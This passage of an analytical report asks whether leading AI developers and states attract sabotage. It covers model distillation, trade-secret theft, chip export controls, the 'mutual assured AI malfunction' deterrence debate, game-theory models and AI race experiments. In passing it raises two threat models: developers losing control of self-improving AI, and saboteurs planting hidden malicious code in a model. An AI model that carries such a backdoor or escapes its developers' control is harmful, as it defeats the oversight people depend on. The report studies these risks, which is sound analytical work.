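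Copying is not sabotage, because the leader's models still work as well as before, but it can reduce the leader's chance of winning by almost as much. The table uses the earlier invented contest, in which three players have scores of 5, 3 and 2, and each player's chance of winning is their share of the total.

| What the player on 2 does | Chance of the player on 5 | Chance of the player on 3 | Chance of the player on 2 |
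|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Takes one point from the leader | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| Gains one point by copying the leader | 0.455 | 0.273 | 0.273 |

For the player on 2, copying is worth more than three times as much as sabotage, and the player in the middle no longer benefits without acting. If copying and sabotage require similar resources, a follower should copy. A copier also has a reason not to harm the leader, since it needs someone to keep producing models worth copying. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned of this dependence in a 2024 paper described in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

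### How much did copying narrow the gap?

The security agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement of distillation's effect.

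Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. They show that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that Beijing encourages it to make AI cheaper, though without telling companies to copy American models. In the 2024 paper, the Shanghai researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train an Alibaba model. Examples like this establish that the practice exists, but they can't show how far behind the Chinese models would be without it. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, with and without the American answers.

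There is one indirect clue about the effect of copying. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one that outsiders can download, or soon will be able to), Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. Most of the new index relies on private questions or answers that developers haven't seen. Copying may improve performance more on familiar tests than on new ones, in which case it narrowed the measured gap more than the real one. But the revised index also tests different kinds of work, and Kimi could be weaker at those for other reasons.

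At talks in Chengdu in July, before the public accusation, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the American official. They reportedly said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

### Theft

Stealing trade secrets is a more serious offence than breaking terms of use, but it has the same effect on the contest, because the thief gains and the owner still has what was copied. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Prosecutors said that Ding was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies while working at Google. The thefts took place in 2022 and 2023. Ding's job gave him access to Google's secrets but not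 to any other company's, which explains the choice of victim at least as well as Google's rank does.

American companies have also accused each other of theft. In September 2025 xAI, which was behind on most measures, sued OpenAI, one of the leaders, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this.

### Damage and delay

An incident counts as sabotage of a leader only if it caused damage or delay, investigators know who was responsible, and the victim's position in AI was part of the reason. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. These strikes meet the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful. Iran was at war with the United States and Israel and was firing at many targets in the Gulf, and Amazon's data centres there served banks and other ordinary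 customers. Amazon is also a giant of cloud computing but not the leading developer of AI models. As with many of the attacks on nuclear sites, a war already under way provided both the motive and the opportunity.

Copying and theft leave more evidence than successful sabotage does. A copied model goes on sale, and a thief may end up in court. Sabotage can look like an accident, so a developer may never learn that someone caused its training run to fail. Victims who do find out may say nothing to avoid alarming customers and investors, and governments may keep what they know secret to protect their sources. A long period without a public case would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had tried sabotage. It would be stronger evidence against large and repeated attacks, which are harder to hide.

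### The country in front slows the one behind

The United States, meanwhile, openly tries to slow a follower. Since October 2022 it has expanded its controls on exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, with some reversals. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security calls the country the global leader in the field. The bureau's rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says the new restrictions "will undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

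The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and addresses a gap in the earlier controls, which let Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips rent time on them in other countries. Anyone who knowingly supplies such chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the centre provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined speed. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, whereas developers train leading models on tens of thousands or more. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Officials will judge applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban.

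Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also now need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company, because officials think chips sent there are more likely to be diverted. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, mentions one company under suspicion, Megaspeed of Singapore, which rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers.

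Ten months earlier the government had loosened the controls. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, set conditions for licensed sales of some chips to China. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by a data-centre services company, identifies the chips as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. One condition capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to American customers. Such a cap makes sense in a contest, where only relative performance counts, because it lets the seller earn some revenue from China while American customers still get more of these chips.

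Whether export controls are sabotage depends partly on how sabotage is defined. They are deliberate, they cost American chip makers sales, and they are meant to hold a rival back. But refusing to sell tools to a competitor doesn't damage anything the competitor owns. The November rule goes further than refusing to sell, because it also restricts what data centres in other countries may do for Chinese customers. The stated reasons for the rule include military ones, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, so winning the race for the best model isn't the only motive. The controls seem to be an open, legal way to delay a rival, and much closer to sabotage than distillation is.

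The controls cover Cuba and Iran as well as China, though neither is near the front in AI, so they also don't show that the United States singles out its strongest rival. Being an adversary explains a country's inclusion better than its rank in AI does, as it did for attacks on nuclear programmes. China is both the closest competitor and an adversary. If an ally were as close behind, how the United States treated it would help separate the two explanations.

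The American agencies also recommend, in their advice on distillation, that AI companies subtly change their answers to suspected copiers to make copying less worthwhile, which could slow followers. This is ordinary protection if the altered answers are merely less useful. But if they leave the copier's model worse than it would have been without copying, the leader has secretly damaged the follower's product, which fits the definition of sabotage quite well.

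Slowing a follower may also encourage it to copy. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese developers who are short of computing power, because an answer that took a lot of computing to produce can be reused many times. Some of the copying that American officials complain about may be a response to American controls on chips, although developers with plenty of chips distil models too.

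### Why a count of incidents would mislead

A simple count of hostile acts would probably show American companies as the most frequent victims, whatever their rivals intended. Their size makes them more exposed, and their larger security teams catch more of the attacks. Suppose rivals attack a leader and a laggard ten times each. The leader detects eight attacks and the press reports six of them, while the laggard detects four and the press reports one. The public record then shows six attacks on the leader and one on the laggard, although both were attacked equally often.

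The September advisory comes from American agencies whose job is to protect American organisations, so it was unlikely to show Chinese companies as victims or American developers copying one another. The figure of millions of requests is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests the American companies received in total and how hard each of them looked for copying. Anthropic may appear against all six names because everyone wanted to copy it, or because it was better at detecting copying.

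Cloud companies and resellers that offer several developers' models could provide a fairer comparison, since copiers send some of their requests through such firms, according to the advisory. One of these firms could apply the same test for suspected copying to every model it carries and publish the number of suspicious requests per million for each developer. That would correct for differences in the developers' size and vigilance, at least for the traffic that passes through the firm.

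## How far can evidence from games and sport inform expectations about AI powers?

Few cases of damage to a leading AI developer are known, so forecasts of sabotage have to rest on reasoning and on comparison with other contests. The best-known forecast is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety founder Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect a state that comes close to dominating AI to face sabotage intended to stop it before it gets there.

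### Why a state close to dominance might be attacked

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It has five steps:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, could give the only state that has it new weapons, perhaps including a way to escape nuclear retaliation.
2. Rivals could not trust that state's promise to use it peacefully.
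3. Once AI systems do AI research without human help, a small lead could become an overwhelming one within months or years. The developer might also lose control of the result, which would endanger everyone.
4. AI projects are vulnerable. The data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.
5. Rivals will therefore threaten to disrupt any project that alarms them, first by secretly interfering with training and if necessary by physical attack. A state that expects this will hold back.

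Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

If the fifth step works perfectly, no sabotage occurs because no one dares to get far enough ahead to provoke it. Players in Gürtler and Münster's model likewise refuse a free step forward in one equilibrium, but in another they all take it. A race between states could settle into either pattern.

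The argument also combines two fears, domination and accidents, and contest theory covers only the first. A state that fears domination has reason to attack the leader, but if it fears an accident, it has reason to attack whoever is most likely to cause one, which could be a careless follower.

### Can rivals see the danger, and could they stop it?

A threat works only if the other side knows what would trigger it and whoever makes the threat can tell when that has happened. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that neither condition holds for AI. AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can advance in steps that each look too small to justify an attack. Developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to rely on spies to find out. *Superintelligence Strategy*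 suggests that states could use the threat of attack to demand inspections, but Abecassis points out that they would need the inspections to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also concludes that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. No rival has taken down the American power grid, but this is weak evidence that the threat worked, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

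Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve much. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even the computer worm at Natanz probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as he and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND had earlier, that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory.

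*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, sets out the opposing case. Computing power is still concentrated in a few places, and protecting it would take time and money, which might let a rival catch up. A saboteur could also hide malicious code in a model, or claim to have done so. Even a false claim could make the owner unwilling to trust the model with military work.

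Abecassis argues that delay alone would not deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. The RAND researchers, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, made the related point that a state loses about as much by stopping a project as it would if an attack ended it, so it might as well continue. Both are good objections to the claim that threats would stop the race, but weaker objections to the claim that sabotage would happen, because a delay can be enough to change who wins a close contest. Rivals also have more reason to carry out their threats if a state ignores them.

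### Would it lead to war?

Mazarr worries most that each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and might attack on a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing for superintelligence creates this danger anyway, and that states could reduce it by agreeing on inspections and starting with mild interference.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk war if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

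Delaney puts numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur:

- a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence;
- a 60 per cent chance, if so, that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months;
- a 60 per cent chance, if both are true, that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

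Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent. But the third claim is about how the leader would respond, so the chance that the leader suffers serious sabotage depends only on the first two, which give 42 per cent. That figure leaves out lesser attacks, such as a cyberattack that delays a developer by two weeks, and Delaney considers cyberattacks the most likely kind. The three estimates are one analyst's judgement. Lowering each by 10 percentage points reduces the product of all three to 15 per cent, and raising each by 10 increases it to 39 per cent.

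### What the models add

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other no matter what the other does, so both sabotage. The rivalry gets worse when the model includes powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of a first strike, but cooperation can become possible when it includes shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

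The first result, mutual sabotage, follows directly from the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. It would also follow in AI rivalry if that rivalry had those payoffs, but the result isn't evidence that it does. The model also has only two players, so it can't be used to predict which rival a saboteur would target.

Most models of AI races leave sabotage out. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a front-runner and a laggard each choose whether to race or pause. If both pause, the front-runner's chance of winning is

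chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−lead ÷ uncertainty))

where uncertainty measures how unpredictable the technology is. This formula can show when sabotage would pay. Suppose an attack shortens the lead by one unit, and uncertainty is 1. If the lead was one unit, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 27 to 50 per cent. If it was four units, the chance rises only from about 2 to 5 per cent. This resembles Gürtler and Münster's prediction that attacks fade as a lead moves out of reach, except that they fade gradually.

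With an uncertainty of 3, the same attack gains the laggard 8 points when the lead is one unit and 6 points when it is four. So when nobody knows which research will succeed, sabotage helps less in a close race than it would in a more predictable one, but it still helps against a distant leader. AI may be closer to this uncertain case than a football match is, because a team three goals down knows roughly how much time it has left.

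### People who play at AI races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simple AI race in pairs. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

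Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just done so. When both had just played Safe, players' odds of choosing Unsafe were also higher the further behind they were. This second result is less certain than the paper's title suggests. It is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it came from an exploratory search after the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. By contrast, among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

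The players could not sabotage each other, so the experiment doesn't test whether leaders attract attacks. It does suggest that a follower can respond to a rival's lead by taking more risks with its own technology instead of attacking. Models in which followers can only sabotage or wait omit this response.

Crisis games give players more choices. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and companies developing AI. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a powerful system, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). This is the closest that AI race games have come to the predicted attack on the leader. But at a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, the country in front tried to slow the one behind, as in the real world. The American team had blocked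 all chip exports to China within about an hour (TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*).

Abecassis has seen the American and Chinese teams in such exercises regularly sabotage each other in secret. This slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even bombing stop AI development. In a crisis exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants took risky options more seriously if they thought the first country to reach human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage. This fits contest theory, in which the value of coming first drives sabotage.

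These players know far more about AI and government than students in Bonn do, but they don't risk a real attack if they misjudge a rival. The organisers also decide what happens after each move. In Paris, the moderator announced that the export ban had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. So if sabotage merely slows AI in a game, the result may show only that the designers expected it to.

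### Comparing the contests

The table compares conditions that affected sabotage in other contests with those in AI.

| Condition | Evidence from other contests | How AI differs | Effect on the forecast of attacks on the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rivals | In three-way mayoral races in Brazil, 79% of runners-up's attacks hit the leader | Two countries are far ahead of the rest, but three companies share the American lead | Lower for any one company |
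| One prize or several | Brazilian candidates attacked their nearest rival more when second place also had value | Nobody knows whether coming first will be worth far more than coming second | Higher if one state could dominate, lower if not |
| Size of the stakes | Bonn workers sabotaged more for a larger prize, but not in proportion | Both sides may think their survival is at stake | Unclear, because retaliation may grow too |
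| Visible standings | Laboratory players worked harder early on when scores were secret | Companies' best models may be private | Fewer attacks on the true leader, more on the wrong target |
| Lead within reach | Yellow cards in football were most common at a one-goal gap | A lead might quickly become permanent | Earlier attacks |
| Cost and retaliation | Judo penalties doubled after the first one became harmless | Open attacks could start a nuclear war | Much lower for open attacks, less so for secret ones |
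| Who decides | Mostly individuals and small teams | Governments with permanent cyber forces | Probably higher for secret attacks |
| Copying as an alternative | Rarely possible | Followers can learn from the leader's models or steal them | Lower while copying works |

### One country, several leaders

A mayoral candidate who brings down the leader removes the main obstacle to winning, but a state that disables the leading AI company may still face another company from the same country close behind. Suppose, for illustration, that the second American company is one month behind the first and the best Chinese company is six months behind it. If China delays the first company by six months, the second becomes the leader, and the American lead over China shrinks only from six months to five. To gain more, China would have to hit several companies, and each attack would increase the risk of discovery.

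Weaker states can also wait for someone else to slow the leader, and players who were far behind in Dato and Nieken's experiment often gave up on sabotage. This suggests that states with little hope of winning the AI race wouldn't attempt sabotage. But Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly suggest that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

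The disagreement comes from a difference between the contests. A mayoral race always produces a mayor, and a candidate with no chance of winning gains little by changing who it is. An AI race could end with nobody dominant, an outcome every loser might prefer. For a state, then,

benefit of an attack = rise in own chance of winning × prize + fall in the chance that a rival dominates × loss avoided

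The first term is zero for a state that cannot win, but the second could be very large. We can therefore infer little about how a state that expects to lose its independence would act from evidence that contestants with no chance of winning give up.

Whether there is one decisive prize matters a great deal here. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and its practical use. Each country might then lead in some field, and no single moment would give one of them control over the rest. He also reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and think using AI throughout the economy is as important as having the best model. If Chinese leaders agree, they have much less reason to attack the leading country than *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes, even if its account of the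 technology is right.

### Timing and secrecy

In most sports, a trailing player knows how long an attack can still help, but nobody knows when, or whether, an AI lead would become permanent. The RAND researchers noted that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then stop them from attacking. A rival that believes this has reason to attack early, when the evidence is weakest.

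Secrecy makes the problem worse. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that can agree to slow down but see each other's progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the further a company can get ahead before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. Hiding a lead may protect a contestant from sabotage, as it seems to have done in laboratory experiments, but it also encourages racing. The Allied attacks on German heavy water show that a state can attack a rival it wrongly believes is ahead.

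More openness might not bring peace. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a balance based on threats of sabotage stays stable only while states can see and damage one another's projects. Both conditions probably hold while training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), checks on research slow the race at first but make the final stage unstable.

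Protecting the leader is controversial. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and fortify its AI systems so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making them more resilient. In contest theory, this makes the leader a less attractive target. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see drastic protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. If so, rivals might attack before the protection was finished.

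### What larger stakes do

Chances of winning, prizes and retaliation fit into one calculation, which leaves out the cost of carrying out the attack:

net gain = rise in chance of winning × prize − chance of attribution × cost of retaliation

Attribution means the victim works out who was responsible. The table applies this to a judo fighter who blocks illegally and to a state that attacks a rival's AI project. All the numbers are invented, and the fighter's units can't be compared with the state's.

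| Act | Expected benefit | Expected retaliation | Net gain | Net gain if only the prize is ten times larger | Net gain if prize and retaliation are both ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal block, penalty harmless | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 1 × 0 = 0 | +2 | +20 | +20 |
| Illegal block, penalty gives the opponent a score | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | −1 | +17 | −10 |
| Secret cyberattack | 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 | 0.3 × 500 = 150 | +50 | +1,850 | +500 |
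| Open missile strike | 0.10 × 10,000 = 1,000 | 1 × 5,000 = 5,000 | −4,000 | +5,000 | −40,000 |

A larger prize can eventually make even a missile strike worthwhile if the harm from retaliation stays the same, but it never makes a bad attack worthwhile if that harm grows in proportion to the prize. In judo, the harm grows in proportion because giving the opponent a score reduces the fighter's chance of winning, and that chance is worth more when the prize is larger.

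Between states, a larger prize could make sabotage either more or less likely. A state about to gain a dominant position has more to defend and may retaliate more harshly. But a nuclear power can already threaten about the worst possible retaliation, so that threat can't grow much as the prize grows, and a larger prize might outweigh it. People who expect preventive attacks tend to stress how much a state would lose to a dominant rival, while sceptics tend to stress the danger of striking a nuclear power. The formula doesn't settle who is right, because both the potential loss and the danger are enormous and nobody has measured either.

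Secrecy matters more to the result than the size of the prize. With these numbers, the cyberattack is worthwhile as long as the chance of attribution is below 40 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because sabotage slows a project whoever is responsible. This is true for the victim, but a saboteur who expects to escape blame has much less reason to hold back. Experience with open attacks on nuclear powers may therefore be a poor guide to secret attacks.

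### Do people behave differently when more is at stake?

A direct test would offer people in the same contest small prizes and then life-changing ones. Researchers have done something similar with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues ran the game in villages in north-east India with sums worth up to several months' pay. People often rejected a small share of a small sum but almost never rejected a similar share of the largest sum.

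Rejecting money to punish an unfair proposer resembles the sabotage Engel and Simon observed when there was no prize to win and harming a partner cost a few cents. If such behaviour becomes rare when it is expensive, envy and spite should explain less of what states do than of what students do, and calculation should explain more. The choice of victims is loosely consistent with this, since candidates for mayor in Brazil singled out the leader much more clearly than students in Bonn singled out the favourite. But the two contests differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole difference to the stakes.

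High stakes don't guarantee careful calculation, though. Professional footballers in Bartling and colleagues' study received more cards when their team was doing worse than expected, with no sign that this helped the team. Rendall and colleagues fear that leaders in a crisis would have to interpret huge amounts of AI-generated data under time pressure. A frightened government might attack even when waiting would serve its interests better.

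### Groups and governments

In laboratory experiments, individuals usually decide whether to sabotage a rival, whereas states and companies make decisions in groups. *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), a review by Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, combined 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in games where players could cooperate or exploit one another. It found that groups were generally more competitive. Leading explanations include fear of the other side and greed, which group members can encourage in one another.

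Most of these groups consisted of a few students, whereas a government has some people whose job is to urge caution and others whose job is to prepare attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja note that cyber commands look for ways to disrupt rivals' technology even when little is at stake, so a state can have the means to attack before its leaders accept Hendrycks and Khoja's theory of superintelligence. The students were suddenly offered the option of sabotage by an experimenter, while large states already fund departments to carry it out. This difference makes small, secret attacks more likely, but it is little help in predicting whether a state would launch missiles.

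### When a follower can copy

A follower in sport can't copy the leader's strength during a match, but an AI developer can train on the outputs of a leader's model or steal the model itself. Delaney gives this as a reason why China might never attack, since it needn't fear domination if it expects to stay close behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that theft can wipe out much of a lead, though it is uncertain which methods states would be willing to use.

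A stolen model is less useful to a state with too few chips to run it widely, as Delaney also points out. American export controls may therefore make stealing models a worse substitute for sabotage. If the controls work so well that China can't keep up even with stolen models, it loses one of its main reasons not to sabotage American projects. Better protection against theft could have the same effect.

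### How general is the mechanism?

There is a good case for using the older evidence, because contestants don't need to understand AI or contest theory to do more of something when it becomes easier or more rewarding. Judo fighters, Spanish football teams and Bonn students all did so, and Brazilian candidates chose their targets much as a simple model predicts. Governments employ people to weigh such incentives, so it would be surprising if they ignored them.

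The case against relying on this evidence is that it shows the direction in which behaviour changes but not how common sabotage will be. Underdogs in Bonn took about three quarters of their opportunities to attack a lone favourite, while runners-up in Brazil attacked the leader in about one race in 20. Averaging such rates would not give a meaningful estimate for China and the United States. Even the usual target depends on the value of second place, and no athlete or student has faced retaliation that could destroy a country.

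Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer comparison than any sport for judging who would be targeted, because the attackers were states that feared what a rival would be able to do. In those attacks, the state that was ahead was more often the attacker than the target. *Superintelligence Strategy* allows for this, since it expects each side to threaten the other, and Delaney notes that the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. Anyone who plans for a Chinese attack on a leading American project should therefore also plan for an American attack on a Chinese project that is catching up.
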